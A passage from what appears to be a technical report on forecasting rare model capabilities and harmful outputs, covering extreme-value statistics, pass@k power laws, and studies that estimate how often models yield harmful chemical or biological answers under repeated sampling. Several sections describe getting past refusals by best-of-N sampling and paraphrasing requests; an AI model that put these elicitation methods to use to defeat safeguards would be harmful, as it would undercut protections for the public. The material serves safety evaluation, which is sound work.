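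*The PORTSEA (Portuguese School of Extremes and Applications) and a few personal* (2024) describes Fisher and Tippett's remedy, which was to approximate the best of a finite number of normal draws by a bounded distribution. Around the level that one draw in 100 exceeds, the normal tail resembles a bounded tail with ξ = −0.13, and around the one-in-1,000 level it resembles one with ξ = −0.08. Letting ξ vary with m reduces the error to the order of 1/(ln m)². A developer who fitted the tail at the one-in-100 level would infer a ceiling 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. The normal distribution has no ceiling, but only about one attempt in 15 million would exceed the inferred one, so the mistake would do no harm.

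Using the limiting value ξ = 0 for normal scores errs in the other direction. It puts the chance that the best of 100 attempts scores more than four standard deviations above the mean at 1.1%, when the true figure is 0.3%. This error at least overstates the risk, but *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) warns that errors of this kind can become severe when someone extrapolates beyond the data. Other distributions can converge even more slowly, and *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012) notes that for some of them, even a million draws may not be enough for the limit to hold.

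It would be worse if the tail behaved differently above the scores already seen. Coles points out that extrapolation assumes the process is smooth enough to continue in the same way. He concedes that this takes "a leap of faith" but defends it by arguing that there is no more credible alternative. The assumption fails in the earlier example of a rare score of 95, because a curve fitted to the ordinary attempts contains no information about the rare one.

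Hydrologists also start with far more data than a developer with five runs. *Introduction extreme value theory (EVT)* (de Haan, 2012) sets the task of estimating a level with a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 100 years of observations. Going from five runs to 500 attempts is an extrapolation by the same factor of 100, with a twentieth of the data. In the rainfall example, Coles began with 17,531 days, of which fewer than 1% passed the cut-off. He rejected a higher cut-off because only six days exceeded it, too few for meaningful inference. The developer has only five scores even before applying a cut-off.

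### Unequal and dependent attempts

The theorems also assume that every attempt comes from the same distribution. Sea levels at Fremantle, in Australia, appear to have risen over the period of the records, which would violate this assumption. Coles says that no general theory covers such cases. In practice, statisticians keep the same family of distributions and let its parameters change, for instance by adding a linear trend. That works when they can see what is changing and have data from across its range. A developer whose runs all use similar recipes has no data to estimate how scores change with a different recipe or a larger budget.

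Independence is easier to relax. Cold winter days, for example, tend to come in spells. If such dependence fades between days that are far apart, and the overall pattern doesn't change with time, the highest value still follows one of the limits in the theorem, with the same ξ. However, the maximum of m dependent draws is lower than that of m independent draws from the same distribution. For large m, it behaves like the maximum of θm independent draws, where θ, the extremal index, is between 0 and 1.

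Roughly speaking, θ is one divided by the average size of a cluster of extreme values. Charras-Garrido and Lezaud give the example of a sequence in which each value is the larger of two neighbouring independent draws. A very high draw then appears twice in a row, so θ is 1/2.

In fine-tuning, a cluster might be ten people who copy the same recipe and get nearly the same score. If 200 attempts came in clusters of ten, the best of them would be about as high as the best of 20 independent attempts. Under a normal distribution, that lowers the expected best from 2.75 to 1.87 standard deviations. Under a power law with ξ = 0.3, it halves the best score. An evaluator who treats all 200 as independent will overestimate the best, which is the safer mistake. Dependence among the developer's own runs is more dangerous, because five runs of nearly the same recipe may contain little more information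 than one.

θ is hard to estimate because the result depends on how the analyst defines a cluster. For winter temperatures at Wooster, Coles got values from 0.16 to 0.42 using different definitions. His estimate of the hundred-year low varied much less, between 25.7 and 27.7 degrees Fahrenheit below zero. Coles also warns that θ = 1 means only that clustering disappears at the most extreme levels. The draws may still be dependent, and may cluster at the levels of practical interest.

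River levels and temperatures are recorded in order, so statisticians can check whether the dependence between measurements fades as they get further apart in time. Fine-tuning attempts have no natural order for such a check. If someone publishes a much better training set and every later actor uses it, all their scores rise together. Because this dependence never fades, the extremal index does not account for it.

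## Why does success under repeated sampling follow a power law?

Because samples cost far less than fine-tuning attempts, repeated sampling has produced the best data on how success grows with the number of tries.

### Results from up to 10,000 samples

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per task from open models of the time. Its measure, coverage, is pass@k averaged over tasks. The benchmarks included MATH (mathematics problems), CodeContests (competitive programming problems) and SWE-bench Lite (fixing reported faults in real software).

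| Model | Benchmark | Fewer samples | More samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% with 1 | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% with 1 | 57% with 10,000 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% with 100 | 98.44% with 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% with 1 | 56% with 250 |

The best single-sample result on SWE-bench Lite was 43% at the time, so a weaker model with 250 tries beat the strongest systems with one try. Repeated sampling did not always help. The Pythia models, a family of small research models, solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 tries.

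Coverage also assumes that someone can recognize a correct answer. Automatic tests can do this for code. On MATH, Brown and colleagues tried picking the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers. The coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest improvement in accuracy from either method was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

For most models and benchmarks, coverage rose along a curve of the form

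−ln(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. When most tasks are solved, −ln(pass@k) is almost the same as the failure rate, 1 − pass@k. The formula then means that each tenfold increase in samples divides the failure rate by the same factor.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) fits this curve to seven Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The exponent b ranged from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. The paper also describes the same pattern in repeated attempts to get past models' refusals.

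The fit is only approximate. For Pythia-160M, the fitted curve gives 0.14% with one sample and 61% with 10,000, while Brown and colleagues measured 0.27% and 57%. They also point out that the fit is poor in some cases, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a benchmark of formal mathematical proofs.

### The puzzle

On any one task, the probability that k independent samples all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. A task with p = 1% has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 samples and a 0.004% chance after 1,000. Under a power law, the failure rate falls far more slowly, and with b = 0.3, ten times as many samples only halve it.

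If Pythia-160M had a 0.27% chance of solving each MATH problem on every sample, the chance that a given problem remained unsolved after 10,000 samples would be about two in a trillion. In fact, 43% of the problems remained unsolved.

To test the exponential formula, Schaeffer and colleagues plotted each of the 128 problems separately and found that performance on each one improved exponentially, as the formula predicts. The power law appears only in the average, so it must come from how p varies from problem to problem.

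When tasks differ in difficulty, more failures always remain after several samples than if every task had the same average p, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p. Easy tasks gain little from extra samples because the first few already solve them, while hard tasks need many more. Unequal difficulty produces a power law only if the hard tasks follow a particular distribution.

### How exponentials add up to a power law

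Suppose that 90% of the tasks in a benchmark have p = 1/10, 9% have p = 1/1,000, 0.9% have p = 1/100,000, and so on, with each group a tenth the size of the one before and a hundred times harder. After 100 samples, the model has solved nearly all of the first group and about a tenth of the second, which leaves 9.1% of all tasks unsolved. After 10,000 samples, it has solved nearly all of the second group and about a tenth of the third, which leaves 0.91%. After a million, 0.091% remain.

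Each hundredfold increase in samples divides the failure rate by ten, which is a power law with b = 0.5. The failure rate within each group falls exponentially, but once the model has solved nearly all of one group, a smaller and much harder group accounts for most of the remaining failures.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general version. Let f(p) be the density of p across tasks, so that the average failure rate is

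1 − pass@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

Their first theorem says that if f(p) is close to C · p^(b−1) for small p, with C and b positive, then for large k

−ln(pass@k) ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. It equals 1 at b = 1 and about 1.77 at b = 0.5. If b is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, so very hard tasks are common. If b is 1, the density is flat near zero. If b is above 1, the density falls to zero as p does, so very hard tasks are rare.

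*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation. When k is large, only tasks with very small p are likely to remain unsolved. After 10,000 samples, for example, a task with p = 0.2% has about one chance in 500 million of remaining unsolved. The derivation can therefore replace f(p) with C · p^(b−1), its form near zero.

Substituting z = pk measures difficulty relative to the number of samples. The factor p^(b−1) dp becomes k^(−b) · z^(b−1) dz, and (1 − z/k)^k approaches e^(−z) as k grows. All the dependence on k is now in the factor k^(−b), which moves outside the integral. The remaining integral, of z^(b−1) e^(−z), is the definition of Γ(b). The failure rate is therefore about C · Γ(b) · k^(−b), and so is −ln(pass@k), because the two are almost equal when the failure rate is small.

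The share of tasks with p below 1/k is (C/b) · k^(−b). The failure rate after k samples is this share multiplied by Γ(1 + b), which lies between 0.88 and 1 when b is between 0 and 1. For exponents like those of the Pythia models, the failure rate is therefore close to the share of tasks that a single sample has less than a 1/k chance of solving.

The second theorem is the converse. If −ln(pass@k) approaches A · k^(−b) for large k, then f(p) must be close to (A/Γ(b)) · p^(b−1) near zero. This holds under the mild conditions that no group of tasks has p exactly equal to zero, and that the density is continuous near zero and doesn't oscillate wildly. We can therefore infer the distribution of the hardest tasks from a true power law in the average. Neither proof requires the units to be tasks, so the same formula would apply to actors who differ in their chance of success.

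Both theorems describe what happens as k goes to infinity, when pass@k is close to 1. The Pythia data do not get that far, and the fitted curve for the smallest model reaches only 26% at 10,000 samples. A straight line on a logarithmic plot over that range is therefore weaker evidence about the tail than it might seem from the theorems. Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at the distribution of single-sample success rates and found that its density rose roughly as a power law as the success rate approached zero.

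### A worked example with a Beta distribution

Beta distributions are convenient for modelling p because they cover the range from 0 to 1 and take many shapes. The density of Beta(b, a) is proportional to p^(b−1) · (1 − p)^(a−1). The first parameter controls how many tasks are very hard, and the second controls how many are very easy.

Take Beta(0.5, 1), whose density is 0.5/√p. The average p is 1/3, so a single sample solves a third of the tasks. However, 10% of tasks have p below 1%, and 1% have p below 0.01%. Here C and b are both 0.5, and C · Γ(b) is 0.886, so the theorem gives

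1 − pass@k ≈ 0.886 / √k

The approximation gives a failure rate of 8.9% at k = 100, already close to the exact 8.8%, and 0.89% at k = 10,000. The table compares exact failure rates under this distribution with those under three others.

| Distribution of p across tasks | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/3 for every task | 67% | 1.7% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Uniform between 0.1 and 1 | 45% | 3.2% | 0.00003% | almost 0 |
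| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 50% | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| Beta(0.5, 1) | 67% | 27% | 8.8% | 0.89% |

The first and last rows have the same average p, so they have the same failure rate after one sample. The two uniform distributions also start with similar failure rates, which diverge with more samples because only one distribution includes tasks with p below 0.1.

Under Beta(0.5, 1), the tenth of tasks with p below 1% accounts for about 85% of the failures at k = 100. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about real benchmarks, noting that distinguishing a task with p = 0.25 from one with p = 0.75 provides almost no information about success at high k, which is one reason forecasts from few samples are difficult.

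The tasks that remain unsolved are also harder on average as the number of samples grows. After 100 failed samples, the average p among unsolved tasks is about one in 200, and after 10,000 it is about one in 20,000. More generally, Meir and colleagues show that whenever the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the distribution of p among tasks still unsolved after k samples approaches Beta(b, k + 1) as k grows.

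For large k, the next sample then solves a fraction of about b/k of the remaining tasks, so the number of unsolved tasks shrinks as k^(−b). Meir and colleagues measured this fraction for a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, by trying every unsolved problem once per round. From the first 15 rounds, they estimated b at 0.34, the same value they got directly from the pass@k curve.

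### Levi's model of task difficulty

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had proposed a Beta model before Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general theorems. Levi imagines a model that has memorized every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it, with a different failure probability for each task. If the success probability p follows Beta(b, a), the average over tasks has an exact formula:

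pass@k = A · [ 1 − Γ(a + b) · Γ(a + k) / ( Γ(a) · Γ(a + b + k) ) ]

For large k, the part in brackets approaches 1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(a)] · k^(−b). The second parameter, a, changes the height of the curve but not its exponent. Levi added the factor A as a ceiling on coverage because real models may never solve some tasks.

Levi fitted the formula to Brown and colleagues' curves and typically got a b of about 0.35 and an a between 2 and 20. With these values, a single sample would solve between 2% and 15% of tasks on average, ignoring the ceiling. At b = 0.35, taking a hundred times as many samples cuts the remaining failures to about a fifth.

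*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) also derives the power law from a Beta distribution of task difficulty. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) fits Beta distributions that put heavy weight on success rates near zero. The fit for Llama-3-70B has a second peak at high success rates, as expected if many tasks are easy for a model and a few are almost impossible.

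Levi also shows that a different model fits the same curves well at large k. This model assumes that all tasks are equally hard but successive tries are correlated, so each adds less than the one before. The i-th try counts as i^(−κ) of an independent try, where κ sets how fast the value of further tries declines. With κ = 1, 10,000 tries count as fewer than ten independent ones, and the failure rate again follows a power law.

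A pass@k curve alone therefore cannot show whether progress is slow because tasks differ or because attempts repeat each other. For samples from a fixed model, the evidence favours differences between tasks, since the samples are independent by design and Schaeffer and colleagues found exponential improvement on each task. Fine-tuning attempts by people who copy each other's recipes would be much closer to Levi's second model.

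### When the power law fails

If p is the same for every task, or never drops below some positive minimum, the average failure rate falls exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds an intermediate case, in which tasks with p close to zero exist but are exponentially rare. The failure rate then falls more slowly than exponentially but faster than any power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that in the tests of refusals, the average failure rate over 159 prompts followed a power law for most models. For Llama 3 8B Instruct it fell much faster, because repeated attempts succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the decline.

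The opposite failure occurs when some tasks are impossible for the model. If p is exactly zero for 5% of tasks, coverage levels off at 95%. Levi's ceiling A allows for this, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* does so by adding a group of tasks with p = 0 to the Beta distribution. A benchmark can also contain an unsolvable task by mistake. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never reached full coverage on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because the answer key had one wrong answer.

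In practice, it is hard to tell an impossible task from a very hard one. If p is one in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 samples will all fail. The Pythia models' complete failure on CodeContests is compatible with either explanation.

A power law also cannot continue forever on a finite benchmark. Once every task but the hardest is almost certain to have been solved, the failure rate falls exponentially, at a speed set by that task. If 128 tasks came from Beta(0.5, 1), only about one would have p below 1 in 16,000, so the power law would break down somewhere beyond 16,000 samples. With b = 0.35, the hardest tasks would be much harder, and the power law could hold for far more samples than anyone has drawn.

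### What the exponent depends on

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why real benchmarks might have the distribution of difficulty that produces a power law. Benchmark designers choose tasks with a spread of difficulty, and researchers may also be more likely to notice and publish results that follow a neat power law. In either case, the power law would depend partly on the choice of tasks and results, not only on the model. Removing the hardest tasks from a benchmark would change the curve even if the model stayed the same, so an exponent measured on school mathematics doesn't apply to tasks in virology or network intrusion.

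The fitted exponent may also depend on how much of the curve the samples cover. Brown and colleagues found that models from the same family have coverage curves of similar shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale. If a better model multiplied every small p by the same factor, its curve would shift in this way and b would stay the same. But the fitted exponents for the Pythia family almost double from the smallest model to the largest. One likely explanation is that 10,000 samples take the larger models further along the same curve, so each fit describes a different part of it.

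### Two kinds of heavy tail

Schaeffer and colleagues call the distribution of p heavy-tailed, referring to its lower end, where tasks pile up near zero. This pile-up slows the growth of average success. A heavy tail at the upper end of the distribution of scores has the opposite effect, making the best result of many fine-tuning attempts grow faster.

Beta(0.5, 1) has a heavy lower tail and a light upper one. The highest p among ten randomly chosen tasks has a median of 0.87, and among 100 tasks the median is 0.986. Since p cannot exceed 1, its upper tail is bounded. In extreme-value theory, this tail has ξ = −1, the same as a uniform distribution.

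By contrast, the number of samples needed to solve a randomly chosen task has a heavy upper tail, with ξ = 1/b = 2, because the chance that it exceeds k is the failure rate, 0.886/√k. Half of all tasks are solved within three samples, yet the average number needed is infinite. Meir and colleagues show that this average is infinite whenever b is below 1, which includes most measured exponents.

Someone who works through a long list of tasks by retrying each one until the model solves it will eventually get stuck on a nearly impossible task. With this approach and b = 0.34, ten times the budget would solve only about 2.2 times as many tasks. Meir and colleagues prove that it is better to try each unsolved task once and then move on to the next. On SWE-bench Lite, this method reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer tries. An attacker who needs to break into any one of many systems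 could use the same method, and the hardest targets would hardly slow them down.

Whether the tail of waiting times is heavy depends on the scale. *DecompRL* (2026) measures a task's difficulty as −ln p and shows that the fitted curve corresponds to a Gumbel distribution of difficulty, which has a light tail. It suggests that a task has several separate sources of difficulty and is as hard as the worst of them. This explanation of the power law is speculative, but the same change of scale turns an exponential tail in the logarithm of task length into a power law in task length itself.

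None of these calculations gives ξ for the scores of fine-tuning attempts. A pass@k curve with b = 0.35 is compatible both with fine-tuning scores that have a ceiling just above the developer's best run and with scores that have a heavy upper tail. The power law of repeated sampling is therefore not evidence that the best fine-tuned model will keep improving as a power of m, because the two depend on different tails.

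The power law still matters when a developer uses repeated sampling to argue that a model can't do a task. If success rates across tasks follow a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, the model fails all of its first 100 attempts on 8.8% of tasks, but solves nine-tenths of those tasks within 9,900 more attempts. A developer who stopped at 100 would be wrong to conclude that the model can't solve the remaining tasks.

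For one specific dangerous task, that task's own p matters more than the average over a benchmark, and the single-task formula applies instead of the power law.

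## How well do small samples forecast rare successes?

When a success is too rare to appear in a test, the developer has to extrapolate from failures. Researchers have tried this with queries and sampled outputs, which are easy enough to produce that they can check the forecast afterwards against a larger sample.

### Measuring how close a failed query came

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, consider a company that tests a chatbot on a few thousand queries before the public sends it billions. If the company draws one output per query and none is harmful, the test gives little more than an upper bound on the risk.

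Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a single sampled response shows the harmful behaviour. Two queries may both produce a refusal when tested once, even if p is one in a thousand for the first and one in a billion for the second.

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured p without sampling. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. They chose one fixed harmful answer and computed its probability from the probabilities of its tokens. This takes a single pass through the model and works even when p is far too small to estimate by sampling.

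They then convert p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score is −2.6 for a p of one in a million, −1.5 for 1%, 0.4 for 50% and 2.3 for 90%. Queries rank in the same order by score as by p, but the score has no upper limit, whereas p cannot exceed 1.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Let S(ψ) be the survival probability, the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that its logarithm falls along a straight line once ψ is high enough:

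ln S(ψ) = c − ψ/σ

In extreme-value terms, this is a tail with ξ = 0 and scale σ. To fit it, Jones and colleagues rank the n test queries by score, estimate the survival probability at the i-th highest score as about i/n, and draw a least-squares line through the ten highest scores only. Setting S to 1/m and solving for ψ gives σ(c + ln m), the score that one query in m exceeds. Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast for the most effective of m later queries. On this line, −ln p for the best query falls as m grows, in proportion to m^(−σ).

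Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the tenth-highest p is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. Then −ln p is 13.8 for the tenth-highest and 9.2 for the highest, so going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies −ln p by two thirds. A line through these two points forecasts a p of 0.2% for the best of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the best of 100,000.

Even if the tail is exactly straight, a slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of its value. The forecast for 100,000 queries becomes 4.4% if the scores climb a third faster than in this example, and 0.5% if they climb a third more slowly.

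The choice of scale matters here too, because a line that is straight for ψ would be curved for p or its logit. Jones and colleagues justify their choice by analogy with training, where a model's average −ln p on ordinary text falls roughly as a power law as training gets longer. Picking the best of more queries is also a kind of optimization. The analogy doesn't guarantee that ξ is zero, and they suggest that later work test the other tail types for each forecast.

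### Results for the most effective query

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of harmful chemical or biological information. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used 100 to 1,000 of these queries as a test set to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared this with what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores.

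The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal forecasts. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these forecasts were useful but some were badly wrong, and a developer with a single test set could not tell whether its forecast was one of the bad ones.

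The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude for different sample sizes.

| Test queries (n) | Method | m = 10,000 | m = 50,000 | m = 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Gumbel-tail | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| 100 | Log-normal | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | Gumbel-tail | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | Log-normal | 2.03 | 2.26 | 2.51 |

With 100 test queries and a forecast for 10,000, the Gumbel-tail method did no better than the log-normal. The ten highest of 100 scores are the top tenth of the distribution, which may not be far enough into the tail for the scores to follow a straight line. With 1,000 queries they are the top hundredth, and the error falls almost tenfold. The figures for m = 10,000 are the most reliable, because 100,000 queries allow up to nine separate tests of such a forecast for each piece of information and model, but only one for a forecast of 50,000 or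 90,000.

The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the log-normal forecasts 72% of the time. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as the mark of an unbiased method, but the forecast is a return level, so even perfect knowledge of the tail would have produced underestimates about 63% of the time. By that standard, the lines fitted by the Gumbel-tail method were clearly too high, which would happen if the true tail were somewhat lighter than exponential, as a normal tail is.

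### Other forecasts from the same line

A developer may also want to know how common dangerous queries are. Jones and colleagues set thresholds for p between 0.1 and 0.9 and forecast the share of queries above each threshold when that share was so small that the test set was unlikely to contain any. A developer whose runs all fall below the capability threshold faces a similar problem. To get high enough values of p, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a single key word in the harmful answer.

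The Gumbel-tail error was 0.84 orders of magnitude (a factor of about seven) with 100 test queries and 0.76 (a factor of about six) with 1,000. The log-normal error rose from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude as the test set grew. More data did not help the log-normal forecasts because most of it came from the middle of the distribution, and a normal curve fitted there did not match the tail. Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts from many test sets halved their error, so much of that error came from chance differences between test sets.

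A third forecast estimated the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of m queries once. This chance can be high even if each query almost never produces one. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries for up to 500,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

A model can give the same information in many different words, so a fixed answer is only a proxy for the behaviour of interest. To measure p without relying on a fixed answer, Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries, at least a million in total, and counted how many contained useful information. The forecast of the highest p was off by 0.17 on average, and it correctly predicted whether the highest p would pass 0.5 in 75% of cases.

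They also tested whether forecasts could help a tester with a fixed budget choose between generating queries with a weaker model and generating a tenth to a hundredth as many with a stronger one. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, while always choosing the more common winner would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. Close cases were hard to predict even with at least 100 queries from each source. A developer faces a similar choice when comparing its own few strong fine-tuning runs with many weaker ones by outsiders.

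All these tests drew the later queries from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study adversaries who adapt to the model, or users whose queries differ from those in the test. Their forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude more queries than the test set.

### Forecasting pass@k from few samples

In repeated sampling on a benchmark, the forecaster has a few samples per task and wants to predict pass@k for a much larger k. The usual method is to compute pass@k for every k up to the number of samples, fit a straight line on logarithmic axes, and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* identifies several statistical faults in this method. The points all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and they also differ in variance. Ordinary regression ignores both problems. The straight line also assumes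 a power law. The benchmark may not follow one, and if it does, the law holds only for large k.

The last fault can mislead even with perfect data. Suppose the failure rate is 0.95/k + 0.05/k^0.2. The first term dominates for small k, and a straight line on log-log axes through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 forecasts a failure rate of 0.03% at k = 10,000. The true rate is 0.8%, about 30 times as high, because the second term accounts for nearly all failures by then. A line fitted too early to a sum of power laws always overstates eventual success, which is safer than understating it in a safety test.

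In the paper's tests, the regression often forecast success rates above 100%. The paper describes fitting a line to the logarithm of pass@k. Brown and colleagues instead modeled the logarithm of −ln(pass@k) as a line, so their forecasts can never exceed 100%. The paper's results may therefore understate how well curve fitting can work.

The alternative is to estimate how p varies across tasks and calculate pass@k from that distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues had already estimated such a distribution by sorting tasks into bins by observed success rate and choosing the scaled Beta distribution that best matched the number of tasks in each bin. The bins let them include tasks with no observed successes, which a Beta density cannot handle directly. They used the fitted distribution to estimate the exponent of the power law but did not forecast beyond their samples.

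When the 2025 paper extended this method to larger k, the forecasts were consistently too low. The binned fit puts too much weight on very hard tasks. It did so even in a simulation of 10,000 tasks with 100 samples each, where p was spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a dangerous capability, this bias would make the model seem safer than it is.

The proposed replacement fits the counts themselves. If p follows Beta(b, a) across tasks, the probability of s successes in t samples on a randomly chosen task is

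C(t, s) · B(s + b, t − s + a) / B(b, a)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density integrate to 1. The forecaster multiplies these probabilities over all tasks and picks the a and b that make the product largest. A task with no successes in ten samples then counts as evidence of a low p, which need not be zero. If the distribution across tasks is Beta(0.5, 1), for example, the average p among such tasks is 4.3%.

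The method also changes how samples are allocated, always sampling next from the task with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favor of the least-tried task. If the forecaster already knew each task's single-sample success rate p, the ideal number of samples for a task would be proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). To forecast pass@1,000, tasks with a success rate of about 1 in 2,000 would therefore get the most samples.

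The next table shows errors in forecasting pass@1,000 in a simulation with 64 tasks and only 256 samples in total. The errors are the square roots of the paper's mean squared errors, in percentage points.

| Fitting method | Equal samples per task | More samples for hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Binned Beta | 17 | 5 |
| Beta fitted to counts | 0.4 | 0.2 |

This test favors the new method because p was drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution. The paper still reports that its method gave the most accurate forecasts on real data from mathematics, programming and adversarial prompts. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'.

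The remaining risk is that p doesn't follow a Beta distribution. Even with unlimited samples, the closest Beta curve may still give the wrong pass@k. This can happen when some tasks are impossible. In a simulation where half the tasks had p = 0.3 and half had p = 0, equal sampling made the forecasts too high, because each impossible task got too few samples to tell it apart from a hard one. The method also assumes that each sample is a fresh draw with the same p, so it doesn't apply to people who learn from their failures.

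A similar approach works for repeated adversarial sampling. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a Beta-based estimator and 100 samples to forecast success rates after 1,000 samples. The estimator's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

### Sampling the tail more efficiently

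Some methods from 2026 reach rare outputs with fewer samples, which reduces the need to extrapolate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They draw outputs from a modified version of the model that produces harmful outputs more often, then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. An output that is a thousand times as likely under the modified model counts as a thousandth of an output. The weighted share of harmful outputs is an unbiased estimate of p for the original model.

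This method gave about the same estimates as direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a p of around one in 10,000. It requires the model's weights, which a developer has, and an automatic judge to recognize harmful outputs. The judge can make mistakes.

Angell and colleagues also show that trying each request once can miss many that a model would comply with over repeated tries. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests with no attempt to get around the models' safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% when they drew 10,000 samples per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

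Angell and colleagues also had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and found that rewording a request could change p by several orders of magnitude. In one case, p rose from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to what users will find with slightly different wording.

They estimated F, the distribution of p across queries, from 30% of the paraphrases. They then used 1 − F(τ)^m to forecast the chance that the highest p among m unseen queries exceeds a threshold τ. The forecasts closely matched the results on the other 70%. This test is much easier than the one Jones and colleagues ran, because the unseen set was little more than twice the size of the set used to estimate F. A random split would also have put paraphrases of nearly every request in both sets.

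In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate tail probabilities without access to the weights. They define a distribution of artificial prompts and score how severe each response is, for example by its length. They set a first severity threshold that, say, one prompt in ten passes. They then generate more prompts by making small changes to those that passed, and raise the threshold so that one in ten of the new prompts passes. The probabilities multiply, so after four such steps they reach responses that only one prompt in 10,000 from the original distribution would produce.

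Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, on ten open-weight models and two closed ones. They studied excessively long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power. They describe the resulting probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, because the study's prompts come from an artificial distribution and not from real users.

### What a fine-tuning evaluation has to work with

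Each of these methods needs either a graded signal below the success threshold or many draws that take little compute, and most use both. Jones and colleagues can compute very small values of p, so they can rank queries that have never produced a harmful output. Eshra and colleagues also score less severe responses, so they can move gradually towards a severe one. The pass@k methods use yes-or-no results, but they combine hundreds of samples across many tasks, some of which succeed.

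A fine-tuning evaluation usually has a graded signal, because each run's benchmark score shows how far the run fell short of the threshold. If every run fails a task completely, the evaluator may still be able to rank the models by the probability they assign to a correct solution. However, Jones and colleagues forecast the same quantity they measured, while a benchmark score is only a proxy for the ability to cause harm.

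When each attempt is a fine-tuning run, the evaluation has few attempts to forecast from. The developer can take 10,000 samples from each of five fine-tuned models and measure those five very precisely, but it still has only five attempts. The Gumbel-tail method uses the ten highest scores, and when those came from 100 draws, it was no better than the log-normal method at forecasting the best of 10,000. Even if all five runs lay on the straight part of the tail, the standard error of the estimated slope would be about half the slope. Eshra and colleagues needed 200 evaluations, which is a modest number of prompts, but 200 fine-tuning runs would be far more than most developers make before a release.

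## Does repeated sampling from a model show what fine-tuning could reach?

Samples usually cost far less than fine-tuning runs, so a developer who can afford only five runs might try to predict from pass@k what more runs would achieve. This could work for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs and rewards the correct ones. It can therefore only reinforce solutions that the model already produces occasionally. On this view, the released model's pass@k at large k is an upper limit on the share of problems that reinforcement learning can train it to solve reliably.

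### Why training may depend on existing successes

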